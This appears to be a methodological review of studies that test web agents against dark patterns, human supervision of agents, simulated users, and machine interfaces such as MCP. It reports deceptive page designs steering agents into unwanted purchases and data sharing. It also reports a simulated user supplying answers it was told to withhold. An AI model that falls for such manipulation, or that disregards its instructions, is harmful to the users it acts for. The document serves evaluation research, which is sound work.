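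A built-in switch is the cleanest of these methods when the researchers can write the site themselves, because they can make the page, the basket and the database agree. Changing the page only in the browser, or on its way there, can leave them inconsistent. If a plugin displays a donation in the kettle shop's basket, the database may still record an order for one kettle, and a checker that reads only the database will pass the run. The researchers must also make sure the change appears in the input the agent uses. WebDecept's redirected links, for example, appear in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot.

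Injecting a pattern into live sites gives researchers the least control, because the rest of the page can change between runs even though the extension inserts the same pattern each time. But people find the pages convincing, and researchers don't have to build their own version of a site like Amazon.

### Do more capable agents fall for more?

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) claim in *DECEPTICON* that dark patterns work better on more capable agents. Their testbed has 600 generated tasks on sites written by language models and 100 tasks on saved copies of real pages. Each agent attempted each task 10 times, and 200 people completed samples of the tasks without knowing about the dark patterns.

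Cuvin and colleagues report that the patterns steered agents in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. The agents' figure holds for four models in the researchers' own simple harness on the generated tasks, ranging from 70.8% for GPT-5 to 78.5% for GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro in between. The patterns steered two agents in other harnesses somewhat less often, Claude Sonnet 4 in 68.3% of tasks and OpenAI's o3 in 59.6%. On the real-world tasks, the rates were 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people. "Over 70%" therefore slightly overstates the results for agents, but the patterns steered every agent far more often than people.

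The generated tasks have control versions without the pattern. All the agents in the main comparison completed at least 98.7% of these, so they could do the tasks themselves. Adding the patterns lowered success rates. GPT-5's, for example, fell from 100% to 26.2%.

The control rate for falling for a pattern was 0.0% for every agent, but this result is less informative. In some tasks the rate has to be zero, because an agent can't buy an add-on that has been removed. In others, the agent should still have the same choice without the pattern. In one run, an agent bought Air Fryer B because its label claimed a big discount, even though Air Fryer A cost the same. I'd expect an agent to sometimes pick B without the label too. A rate of zero over hundreds of tasks suggests that the researchers didn't count such choices on the control pages.

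The real-world tasks have no control versions, because the researchers couldn't remove the pattern from a real site. Those results are plain rates.

Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5-VL. The pattern worked in 38.5% of runs with the smallest (3 billion parameters) and 73.7% with the largest (72 billion). Task success also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%.

I doubt this shows that larger models are easier to fool. They may be manipulated more often because they get further through the task, which is still bad for their users. The smallest model's two percentages add up to 50.2%, so in at least 49.8% of its runs it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. Many of those runs may have failed for ordinary reasons, as the weak agents in TrickyArena did. Among the runs that ended in success, manipulation or both, the pattern worked in at least 76.6% for the smallest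 model and at least 73.7% for the largest. The smallest model's success rate on the control pages would help to test whether getting further explains the difference.

The same problem affects the result on reasoning. The pattern worked in 37.6% of runs when Gemini 2.5 Flash could use up to 256 tokens for reasoning, and in 71.2% when it could use up to 16,384. With the smaller limit, at least 46% of runs ended in neither success nor manipulation. For o3, more reasoning effort made no clear difference.

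Some evidence suggests, though, that more reasoning can give an agent more opportunity to find a justification for following a pop-up. In one task, a pop-up urges the shopper to buy Air Fryer B before it's gone forever. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini dismissed it as "classic marketing" and bought something else. With the larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought Air Fryer B. This is one pair of runs, and the reasoning trace may not reflect the cause, so I'd treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

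Comparisons between model generations don't support a general rule that stronger models are deceived more often. GPT-5 was deceived less often than GPT-4o in the same harness. In WebDecept, GPT-5.1 ignored every version of the pop-up that GPT-4o clicked in about half of its runs, but it was no better than GPT-4o at noticing the inflated price.

### Changing the instruction as well as the page

Researchers can also keep the page fixed and vary the instructions, for example by adding a safety warning. In DECEPTICON, GPT-4o fell for dark patterns 78.5% of the time, which dropped to 59.6% when its instructions explained the patterns and told it to avoid them. Ersoy and colleagues told agents how to avoid the specific pattern they were about to meet, and the agents still fell for it 43.0% of the time, although this was a small test with two scenarios per agent.

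Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, varied the user's values instead. They built replicas of Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, with 14 tasks such as buying milk or renting a car. The instruction described a user called Sarah with one of 12 personas. Six described a broad value, such as frugality or tradition, and six a concrete preference, such as vegan products or luxury. A baseline instruction gave only the task. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same harness, plus OpenAI's Operator.

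The personas changed what the agents did. An agent acting for someone who valued universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) might pick organic milk, and one acting for a traditionalist might look for a family-owned café. The researchers broke each run into pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and scored how similar the runs were from 0 to 1. Runs with the same persona averaged 0.17, compared with 0.08 for runs with different personas. Both scores are low, so even agents with the same instructions took quite different routes.

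Without a persona, the agents tended to choose cheap and highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they chose were among the cheapest 40% on offer. This tendency is plausible, but the 14 tasks and four agents produced only 55 valid baseline runs, or about one for each combination, so any claim about headphones is based on about four purchases.

Six of the 14 tasks also had promotional badges on some products, such as "best seller" or a discount. Agents took about half as many steps on those tasks. With the value personas, GPT-4o averaged 2.60 steps with badges and 5.86 without, and Claude averaged 3.40 and 6.36. The difference for Operator was smaller and not statistically significant. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that the badges led the agents to stop exploring sooner.

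The experiment can't establish that, because the badges were always on the same six tasks. Comparing tasks with and without badges therefore also compares those six tasks with the other eight. The researchers note that shopping tasks took fewer steps than car rental. They ran a regression that controlled for the type of task, but no regression can fully separate the effect of a badge from the effect of its task when the task never appears without the badge. Showing every task both with and without badges, using the same sites and agents, would have answered the question.

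The observations within a single page are more persuasive. When the user valued frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable headphones without one cost less. This could still be partly a preference for products near the top of the page. Moving the badge would have tested this.

They also found that runs consistent with the persona's values took an average of 1.77 more steps than runs that went against them. They describe the relationship as medium to large, explaining 13% of the variation, but their test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies about 3%. They didn't set the number of steps, so some tasks may both take longer and make the values easier to follow.

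### When each pattern appears on only one page

Even a well-controlled comparison on one page doesn't show how well a type of pattern works in general. For example, agents in SusBench avoided social proof more than 85% of the time, but in DECEPTICON it steered GPT-5 in 88.6% of attempts. Both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models can't explain a gap this large.

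I suspect the differences between the pages matter more than the differences between the harnesses. In SusBench's example, a fake claim of popularity appears above an offer of a free trial that the user never asked for, and the agent can click "No, thanks" and continue. In DECEPTICON, social proof includes reviews and messages about how many people are viewing a product. An agent that has to choose a good product has a reason to pay attention to those, as a person would. Both results can be right for the pages they tested, but neither measures the effect of social proof on agents in general.

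The same confusion can affect a ranking of patterns within one study. In TrickyArena, patterns that obstruct the user worked 52.2% of the time, and patterns that sneak something past the user worked 33.9% of the time. But obstructive pop-ups often appear near the start of a task, while a sneaked-in warranty can only affect agents that reach the checkout, so an agent that gives up halfway counts as resisting it. A fair comparison would need to put the patterns at the same point in the same tasks.

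Testing only one page can also hide an effect if an agent already fails the task there every time. Ersoy and colleagues made eight variants of one subscription pop-up, changing its code, its appearance or both. One variant replaced the text on the buttons with pictures of text. Three of the agents got different results with this variant, mostly completing the task less often. The other three showed no change, but they had already failed the task and avoided the pattern every time, so this isn't evidence that they are robust.

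A better design is to put each pattern on several pages, give every page its own control version and calculate the effect for each page. Suppose a ticked box adds 15 points in the kettle shop, 2 on a hotel site and 31 on a ticket site. The average is 16, but the spread is more useful because it shows that the effect on a fourth site may be far from 16.

These results may also not hold for newer models. The main TrickyArena results come from GPT-4o, and the human-values study used models from 2024 and 2025. SusBench and DECEPTICON go up to GPT-5, and the newest model named in the studies covered here is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, which WebDecept tested. Each study uses its own pages, so the later ones don't replicate the earlier ones. Running a current model on the original TrickyArena sites would test much more directly whether the earlier results still hold.

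Finally, features can have different effects together than they do alone. With vision switched off, an agent using BrowserUse ignored a request for political donations on TrickyArena's news site when the request was the only dark pattern. When the site also had three obstructive pop-ups, the agent opened several of them, kept clicking on elements behind them and hit "donate now". Testing the donation request and the pop-ups separately would have missed this. But testing every combination soon requires too many versions of the page, because each feature that can be on or off doubles the number. Ten features would need 1,024 versions.

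## Agent alone, person alone, or person supervising

In most of the experiments described so far, the agent acted alone. People who use commercial agents can often watch them work, and some agents ask before placing an order. A test without a person can't show whether this supervision helps.

An agent-only test measures what the agent does by itself. A human-only test on the same pages shows whether people can do the task and how well a dark pattern works on them. In a supervised test, the person can step in while the agent operates the site, so the score reflects their combined performance. Researchers can also use a fourth mode, review, in which a person checks the agent's work after the run.

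A supervised result supports two different comparisons:

`benefit of adding a supervisor = P(avoided | supervised) − P(avoided | agent alone)`

`benefit of delegating = P(avoided | supervised) − P(avoided | person alone)`

Suppose the newsletter box in the kettle shop is ticked by default, and the agent alone unticks it in 30 of 100 runs, supervised agents in 50, and people shopping for themselves in 60. Supervision improves the agent's result by 20 percentage points, but customers still do better without the agent.

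### What has to match between modes

Comparing agents with people requires giving both the same pages and the same goal. If only the agent's instructions include "without signing up for emails", a person who leaves the email sign-up box ticked has done nothing wrong. The human baselines in SusBench and DECEPTICON are useful because people and agents were tested on the same dark patterns.

The agent and the people also need the same personal data in all three conditions. An agent without a delivery address has to stop at a form that a person could fill in from memory. If the people use their real addresses and the agent uses an invented one, only the people risk exposing private information.

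When comparing people with agents, it is easy to overlook whether each is allowed to stop. People often leave a website that asks for too much, which is a good way to avoid a dark pattern, but an agent told to finish the task can't do this.

Agents and people still differ in other ways, however carefully researchers match their instructions. A person sees a small box with a tick in it, while an agent that reads the accessibility tree receives the word "checked" in the same plain text as everything else. A pattern that depends on colour or size may not reach this agent. Agents and people also work at different speeds, so a countdown timer doesn't put them under the same pressure. People get tired and learn from one task to the next, whereas an agent can start every run fresh and loses nothing if it overspends.

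### Sixteen dark patterns in three modes

Tang and colleagues used the same 16 websites in all three main modes. They built the sites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, and each site had one dark pattern and one task.

In the first phase, six agents worked alone. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) running in the Browser Use harness. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial agents built to operate computers. All six received invented personal details and were told they could stop if they felt stuck or didn't want to continue.

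All six agents avoided the patterns that relied on visual emphasis, emotional language, social proof, scarcity, urgency or shaming. But all four general-purpose models left a pre-ticked box selected that let the site share personal information for advertising, and all four bought an extra product that a shop had slipped into the basket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the duplicate item in its reasoning trace but still went to the checkout.

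Some of the successes are weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. In the urgency task, for example, the agent had to buy paperclips, and avoiding the pattern meant choosing a product without a countdown timer. Agents often took the first or cheapest option, so their score partly depended on which product had the timer. A control version would have shown how often they chose that product when it had no timer. The study also reports only one outcome for each agent on each site, which further weakens the individual results.

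Operator did best. It avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five sites. On four of those five, the task was to subscribe to a content creator. Operator's safety policy requires it to ask before certain sensitive actions, including subscriptions, so it may have stopped because of the subscription and not the dark pattern. A subscription page without a dark pattern would have tested this.

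In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. The researchers chose Operator, the strongest agent, so that supervisors would not merely be correcting an obviously weak one. They rotated the tasks and modes across participants so that neither mode always came first. Participants could skip a task in either mode.

These are the results for the five patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask, plus the extra product in the basket. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages and the number of participants.

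| Dark pattern | Operator alone | Person alone: avoided | Person supervising: avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Defaults (pre-ticked consent box) | asked | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 80.0% (8 of 10) |
| Trick Questions (confusingly worded consent box) | asked | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 81.8% (9 of 11) |
| Forced Communication or Disclosure (subscribing means sharing data) | asked | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |
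| Hidden Information (data sharing buried in the terms) | asked | 20.0% (2 of 10) | 33.3% (4 of 12) |
| Forced Registration (no comment without an account) | asked | 40.0% (4 of 10) | 25.0% (3 of 12) |
| Hiding Information (extra product in the basket) | avoided | 70.0% (7 of 10) | 100.0% (12 of 12) |

On average across the 16 patterns, people avoided the pattern 72.0% of the time when alone and 84.5% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

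People and agents failed for different reasons. People skimmed the terms, or agreed to register because they had come to expect it from using other websites. They were better than the general-purpose models at noticing unwanted results, such as two packs of paper towels when they had meant to buy one.

### What the supervisors could do

The supervisors watched a recording of Operator doing the task, rather than a live run, with its plan in text beside the browser. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. Tang and colleagues used recordings to avoid long waits and to show everyone the same agent behaviour. This helps when comparing people with each other, but it limits what we can conclude from the avoidance rate.

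A supervisor could succeed by doing nothing. If the recordings matched Operator's behaviour in the first phase, the agent had already avoided 11 of the patterns, and anyone who let the video play would be counted as avoiding them. On those 11, the average avoidance rate was 90% for people alone and 98% for supervisors. The interviews support this explanation. In 17 instances, the researchers attributed success under supervision to the participant not noticing the pattern because of the video's pace or the limited view.

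The five patterns on which Operator stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisors, because their answers mattered. The average on these was 33% for people alone and 54% for supervisors. That is an improvement if it holds up, but supervisors still let the agent go ahead almost half the time. Nine of the 12 did so in the Forced Registration task. Scoring an agent as safe because it asks for confirmation assumes that the person will answer well, which these supervisors often didn't.

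**Skipping the task counted as success.** For Forced Registration, Forced Communication or Disclosure, and Hidden Information, the only way to avoid the pattern was to skip the task. In the registration task, the site demanded an account before the person could comment on a video. Someone who created one may have understood the demand and decided that commenting was worth it. The 40.0% and 25.0% figures therefore measure willingness to give up as much as resistance to manipulation.

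Supervisors also stopped tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. This raised their avoidance rate even when they hadn't identified the pattern. A supervisor who skipped every subscription would get a perfect score on all four subscription tasks without completing any of them. The rate at which people completed the task without the harm would have revealed this problem.

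Each percentage comes from about 10 to 12 people. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for Bad Defaults and 0.18 for Trick Questions. With 16 patterns to compare, one p-value of 0.04 is unremarkable. The evidence that supervision did harm in Forced Registration is weaker still. If one person in each group had acted differently, the rates would have been 30% for people working alone and 33% for people supervising. The average over all the tasks is more informative than any one row of the table.

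The participants also had a growing reason to be suspicious. They weren't told at the start that the study was about dark patterns, but a questionnaire after each task defined deceptive design and asked whether they had seen any. By the second task, an attentive participant would probably have been looking for tricks. Counterbalancing spreads this effect over the two modes, but it can't make the participants behave like people shopping at home. Their suspicion also makes them harder to compare with agents that had no memory of the earlier sites. Participants also had little reason to guard the personal details, which belonged to an invented customer.

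### Narrowed attention

Tang and colleagues found that supervisors focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the surrounding page, an effect the team calls attentional tunnelling. Four participants said they looked only at the product that Operator selected. Another said that the agent had clicked a product and "I did not even see other ones."

The questionnaire results are weakly consistent with this. Participants reported seeing no deceptive design in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. With about 176 answers in each mode, this seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

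The recording could also have produced much of the narrowing. Supervisors can't scroll down or open another tab in a video, so they see only what the agent saw. And if Operator picked a product before reaching the one with the misleading claim, there was less deception to notice. To separate these explanations, researchers could give people the same recording along with a browser for exploring the site.

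The split screen was also a problem. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's plan and its actions, often missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less time to read the page. Many assumed it was looking for the lowest price.

### Letting the supervisor take over

A supervisor who notices the ticked newsletter box in the kettle shop should be able to clear it and let the agent continue. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes a prototype that allows this. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, pause the agent, take over the browser and hand it back. The agent also asks for approval before actions that it judges hard to reverse, and the user can set how often it asks.

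The test can then have three outcomes: the task finished without the harm, the task finished with the harm, or the person stopped it. Suppose 100 people supervise the kettle purchase. Thirty clear the box and let the agent finish, 50 stop the run, and 20 let it subscribe them. The avoidance rate is 80%, but only 30 people get a kettle without the emails. A design with only "continue" and "skip" can't show how many of the 50 would have fixed the problem if given the option.

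A supervisor who takes over also has to do more than press "skip". They have to find the box, change it and leave the page in a state the agent can continue from. The agent may then undo the correction or lose track of the task. These failures happen only when a person and a working agent share the page, so recordings can't measure them.

The drawback of a live agent is that no two supervisors see quite the same run. One agent may clear the checkbox before its supervisor needs to step in, while another gets stuck in the search results. Researchers can reduce this variation by starting every session from the same saved state, for example with the kettle in the basket and the checkout page open. Supervisors can watch a recording of how the agent got there, and the agent can then run live.

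When a person supervises the agent, the log has to show which of them performed each action, because a cleared checkbox looks the same in the database whoever cleared it. The frequency of approval requests also has to stay fixed. An agent that requests approval before every click gives the person more chances to catch a problem, but also more reason to stop reading the requests.

A live test also needs pages with no dark pattern. If supervisors intervene in 70% of runs with a pre-ticked box and 65% of runs without one, they are mostly intervening regardless of the box.

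### Checking the work afterwards

Watching an agent takes time that the agent was supposed to save. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) object to constant monitoring for this reason and propose better support for reviewing the run afterward.

Reading the whole log is a poor alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that 96 recorded runs on public websites averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 mattered for checking the answer. The rest included loading home pages, failed clicks and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that the agent relied on. It reopens them as working web pages with the agent's filters and searches in place, and highlights the relevant parts. A reviewer who finds that the agent searched for flats in the wrong city can correct the location on the page and see the new results.

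In the test, 14 people each checked eight of the agent's answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also offered a list of the agent's actions. Half of the answers were wrong, and everyone reviewed the same runs. On the tasks people got right, checking took an average of 130.4 seconds with HANSEL and 167.7 seconds without it.

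HANSEL did not produce a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. People submitted the right answer in 82.1% of trials with it and 75.0% without it. When the agent was wrong, they got to the right answer in 67.9% of trials with HANSEL and 60.7% without it. There were 28 such trials with each interface, so the difference is two trials. Even with HANSEL, almost a third of the agent's errors led to a wrong final answer.

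Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. A tool that makes people faster and more confident but leaves their accuracy about the same could make them too trusting, particularly if the agent is usually right. In this study the agent was wrong half the time and a researcher was watching, so participants were probably more careful than they would be at home.

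HANSEL's tasks had definite answers, such as a price or the most recent post, and the study didn't test dark patterns. Its method of selecting pages might miss dark patterns because the model looks for evidence that supports the final answer. If the task is to find the cheapest kettle, for example, a ticked newsletter box doesn't support the answer. Even for ordinary evidence, the model missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators had marked as relevant.

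Reviewing a run afterwards also comes too late to prevent errors. Someone who discovers the subscription then can cancel it, but the shop already has the address. Researchers could measure this directly on a controlled site by planting a known error in a recorded run and checking whether the reviewer finds it, how long that takes and whether the shop still allows a correction. The set also needs some runs without errors, because people sometimes submit a wrong answer when the agent was right. This happened in one of 28 such trials with HANSEL and three of 28 with the ordinary interface.

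### Whether agents can stand in for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to know whether agent-only runs can predict what people would do. The 16-pattern study gives reason to doubt it. All four general-purpose models bought the extra product, while seven of ten people working alone removed it, so an estimate of the effect on shoppers based on those agents would have been far too high.

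Agents might still predict how an average changes when a page changes, even if they don't act like any particular person. Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SimGym* at the e-commerce company Shopify. They used real experiments from 50 shops in which some visitors saw the existing design and others saw a new one. Each experiment had measured how the new design changed the share of visitors who put something in the basket. They then sent 600 agents through the two versions of each shop and compared the change in the agents' behavior with the change in the visitors'.

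The agents correctly predicted the direction of the change for 77% of shops, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 87%. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.55, which means a linear relationship with the predictions accounts for about 30% of the variation in actual changes between shops.

This is decent evidence that agents can help a shop decide which designs to try first. They aren't accurate enough to replace the human experiment, since they predicted the wrong direction for almost one shop in four. The value of the 77% score also depends on how often the new designs helped. If they had helped in 70% of the shops, always predicting an improvement would have scored 70%.

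The agents needed a lot of information about real customers to do this well. Li and colleagues used records of past visits to give each agent a buyer profile, with traits such as price sensitivity and how thoroughly the buyer explores a site. Without these profiles, agents given a product to look for and a guide to deciding whether to buy got the direction right for 44% of shops, and agents given only the product got it right for 51%. Guessing would get about 50%. Removing the agents' memory of earlier steps also lowered the result, to 42%, largely because many of them kept repeating the same steps. An ordinary shopping agent without such a profile is therefore a poor substitute for customers, even when it shops competently.

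The comparison also covers only one type of visitor, whom the researchers call skimmers. They account for 26.4% of sessions and add something to the basket in 9.5% of those. More committed shoppers are rarer but buy more, so skimmers account for only about 29% of the sessions in which a visitor adds something to the basket. Changes among skimmers tracked changes across all visitors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. But the study measured responses to new visual designs, and agents that predict those responses may not predict who falls for a trick question.

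Researchers can also simulate the person who supervises the agent. Microsoft Research did this when it evaluated Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task.

That extra information included a human-written plan for the task, which usually contained the answer. The simulated user was instructed not to reveal the answer, but in 18% of tasks the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The result shows that Magentic-UI can use good help. Microsoft Research calls such results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users can also be distracted or mistaken, and few have a written solution to consult.

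*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on the retail tasks in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests by chat, such as changing an order. The agent doesn't operate a website, but the comparison bears on any test in which a model plays the user. The agent was always GPT-4o, and its success rate across all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer.

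The success rate with participants from the United States was 45.2%. This is not comparable to the 67.0% to 75.9%, because the participants worked on only 18 of the 115 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose these to cover six levels of difficulty equally, from tasks that GPT-4o never completed in five attempts with a simulated user to tasks that it always completed. The average with simulated users on this set was therefore 50%, only about five points above the result with people.

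The levels disagreed much more than the average. The researchers measured this with a calibration error:

`E = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|`

`h_i` is the success rate with people at difficulty level `i`, `s_i` is the rate with simulated users, and `w_i` is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the US participants, `E` was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably an artefact, because a task that fails five times in a row may still have a success rate above zero. But results with simulated users were clearly a poor guide to which tasks were hard.

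The simulated users also matched some groups less closely than others. The calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the success rates with these groups were 50.6% and 39.4%. A test with a single simulated user would not show these differences.

The causes of failure matter most for a test of supervision. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. The user was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with real people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, who seemed to follow their instructions more precisely. A simulated supervisor is useful for checking that the pause button works and that the agent can resume after an interruption. But supervised tests are largely meant to measure how often people overlook something or approve the wrong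 action, and a simulated supervisor that makes fewer of those mistakes will make supervision look more effective than it is.

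## Human-facing pages and machine interfaces

The "agent version" of a website can mean the ordinary pages with an agent operating them, as in the previous section, or a machine interface to the same products and database.

### Buying the kettle both ways

Suppose the kettle shop also runs an MCP server. At the start of a run, the harness requests a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. The list gives each tool's name, description and parameters. The agent then sends commands instead of clicks and receives structured data instead of pages.

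| Step | Ordinary pages | MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Find the kettle | Types "kettle", sorts by price, receives a results page | Sends `search_products(query="kettle", sort="price")`, receives a list with `{"id": 4471, "name": "Basic kettle, 1 litre", "price": 16}` |
| Fill the basket | Clicks the product, then "Add to basket", receives a new page each time | Sends `add_to_basket(id=4471, quantity=1)`, receives `{"items": 1, "total": 16}` |
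| Order | Receives the checkout with the ticked newsletter box, sends `click [140]` and `click [143]` | Sends `place_order(newsletter=false)`, receives `{"status": "confirmed"}` |

Whether the agent uses the human-facing pages or the machine interface, the same order ends up in the database, so one checker can score both. Either way, the £4 descaler comes first in the search results, and the agent has to recognise that it isn't a kettle.

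The newsletter trap may not carry over to a machine interface. If `place_order` has no newsletter parameter and the server never subscribes anyone, the trap is gone. If the parameter is optional and defaults to `true`, an agent that omits it subscribes the customer, much as it would by ignoring the ticked box. If the parameter is required, the agent has to choose. Whoever writes the server makes this decision, perhaps without noticing, and it can change the result more than the choice of model does.

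### Four interfaces to the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways of shopping at the same four simulated electronics shops. The shops list 4,421 product offers between them. The 91 tasks range from finding every offer for a particular processor to completing a checkout. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through each interface:

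- **HTML.** The agent clicks and types on the ordinary pages. It receives the accessibility tree without screenshots, which had lowered performance in earlier experiments on these shops.
- **RAG (retrieval-augmented generation).** A search engine crawls all four shops beforehand and strips out menus and markup. The agent searches this index without visiting the shops, and buys by calling functions.
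- **MCP.** Each shop has its own server, with its own function names and data format.
- **NLWeb.** Each shop accepts a question in ordinary language, such as "laptops under $1000 with 16GB RAM", and returns product records in a format that all the shops share. The agent buys through MCP tools.

A search task counts as complete only if the agent returns exactly the right set of products. The F1 score gives partial credit:

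`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

`P` (precision) is the share of returned products that are correct, and `R` (recall) is the share of correct products that the agent returned. An agent that returns three of the four correct products and one wrong product has `P = R = 0.75`, so its F1 is 0.75, although it hasn't completed the task.

These are the averages over the four models, with tokens, cost and time per task:

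| Interface | Completion | F1 | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The savings are large because even a simple search requires the HTML agent to load a page, fill in a form and read the results. It averaged 23 steps per task.

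The gain in accuracy from machine interfaces depended on the task. For clearly specified products, F1 was 0.77 with HTML and at least 0.90 with the other interfaces. For vague requests, such as a keyboard suited to working remotely, F1 was 0.63 with HTML, compared with 0.61 with RAG and 0.59 with MCP. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 basket and checkout tasks through the HTML pages, while GPT-5 completed 10. No model completed all 15 through any other interface.

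The interfaces also differed in how they searched. The HTML agent used each shop's own search box, while agents on the other three interfaces used a search engine that matches products by meaning. Some of the gain on specific products may come from this better search. Putting the same search engine behind the search box on the ordinary pages would separate the two effects.

Comparing MCP with NLWeb is cleaner because both use the same kind of search. Agents used about half as many tokens with NLWeb's shared format and plain-language queries, but F1 hardly changed.

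Structured data also didn't make the agents good at choosing products. Steiner and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made through the three interfaces other than HTML. With MCP, the two models returned 330 wrong products and missed 99 right ones. With RAG, they returned 96 wrong products and missed 147 right ones.

### When the machine interface lacks a function

The simulated shops' MCP servers could do everything the tasks required. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a server that covers only part of the software is a much bigger handicap. It used ten desktop applications, including Visual Studio Code and the 3D program Blender.

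Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 201 tasks three times in each of three conditions, with a limit of 300 seconds per attempt. The GUI-only agent had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The MCP-only agent had only the functions that the application's MCP server offered, and the hybrid agent had both sets of tools. The checkers read signals from inside the application, so the same checker worked in all three conditions.

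| Steps a person needs | Tasks | GUI-only | MCP-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 73 | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5–10 | 83 | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| 10+ | 45 | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |
| All | 201 | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

Missing functions caused 48% of the MCP-only agent's failures. *GUI vs. CLI* similarly reports that much of the deficit of agents that work through text commands comes from gaps in what the commands cover.

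The hybrid agent completed nine more tasks than the GUI-only agent, seven of them in the longest group. The time limit could account for all nine, because the GUI-only agent ran out of time on 11 tasks, about 19% of its failures, while the hybrid agent did so on about one. A fixed limit in seconds favours the faster interface, which is reasonable if speed matters to the user but misleading if the score is meant to measure ability.

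The GUI-only agent could also run shell commands, so 70.65% probably overstates what it could do with only a mouse and keyboard. Every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that each task was scored as a single pass or fail, not as an average over three attempts. If one success in three was enough to pass, a user who runs the agent once should expect a lower success rate.

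The gap can nearly disappear when both interfaces offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave an agent identical operations through a screen and through a text API, for tasks that included navigating a 3D scene and marking objects in a video. Scores differed by at most four points, and the screen did better on two of the four types of task. This suggests that a current model loses very little accuracy by clicking instead of calling an API, but it is weak evidence about cluttered shop pages because the researchers designed these screens for the agent.

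### Ten years of releases as an experiment

Researchers who design several interfaces for an experiment may build in their own ideas about what helps agents. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) avoids this by using old releases of real software. Developers keep revising an application's interface while its main functions stay much the same, so the study kept the task, agent and checker the same and varied only the installed release.

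The test covered four releases of each of six desktop applications. Each of its 255 tasks required a finished file, such as a map or a slide deck. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash used the programming interface and never the screen. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. The largest gains were in QGIS, a mapping program, where Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in intervals of equal width. With the oldest release, the agent had to work out eleven intervals itself and failed after 33 turns. The newest release has a single operation for this, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

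Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to discoverability, which is how easily an agent can find and understand an operation, and granularity, which is how closely one operation matches something a user wants done. The logs support this explanation only loosely. On the QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, it explored as much as before but used 30% fewer operations. DeepSeek explored 31% less but used 4% more operations.

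A new release can also fix bugs, and the models may have seen more about some releases than others during training. The researchers removed tasks that at least one release didn't support, which deals with the most obvious of these problems.

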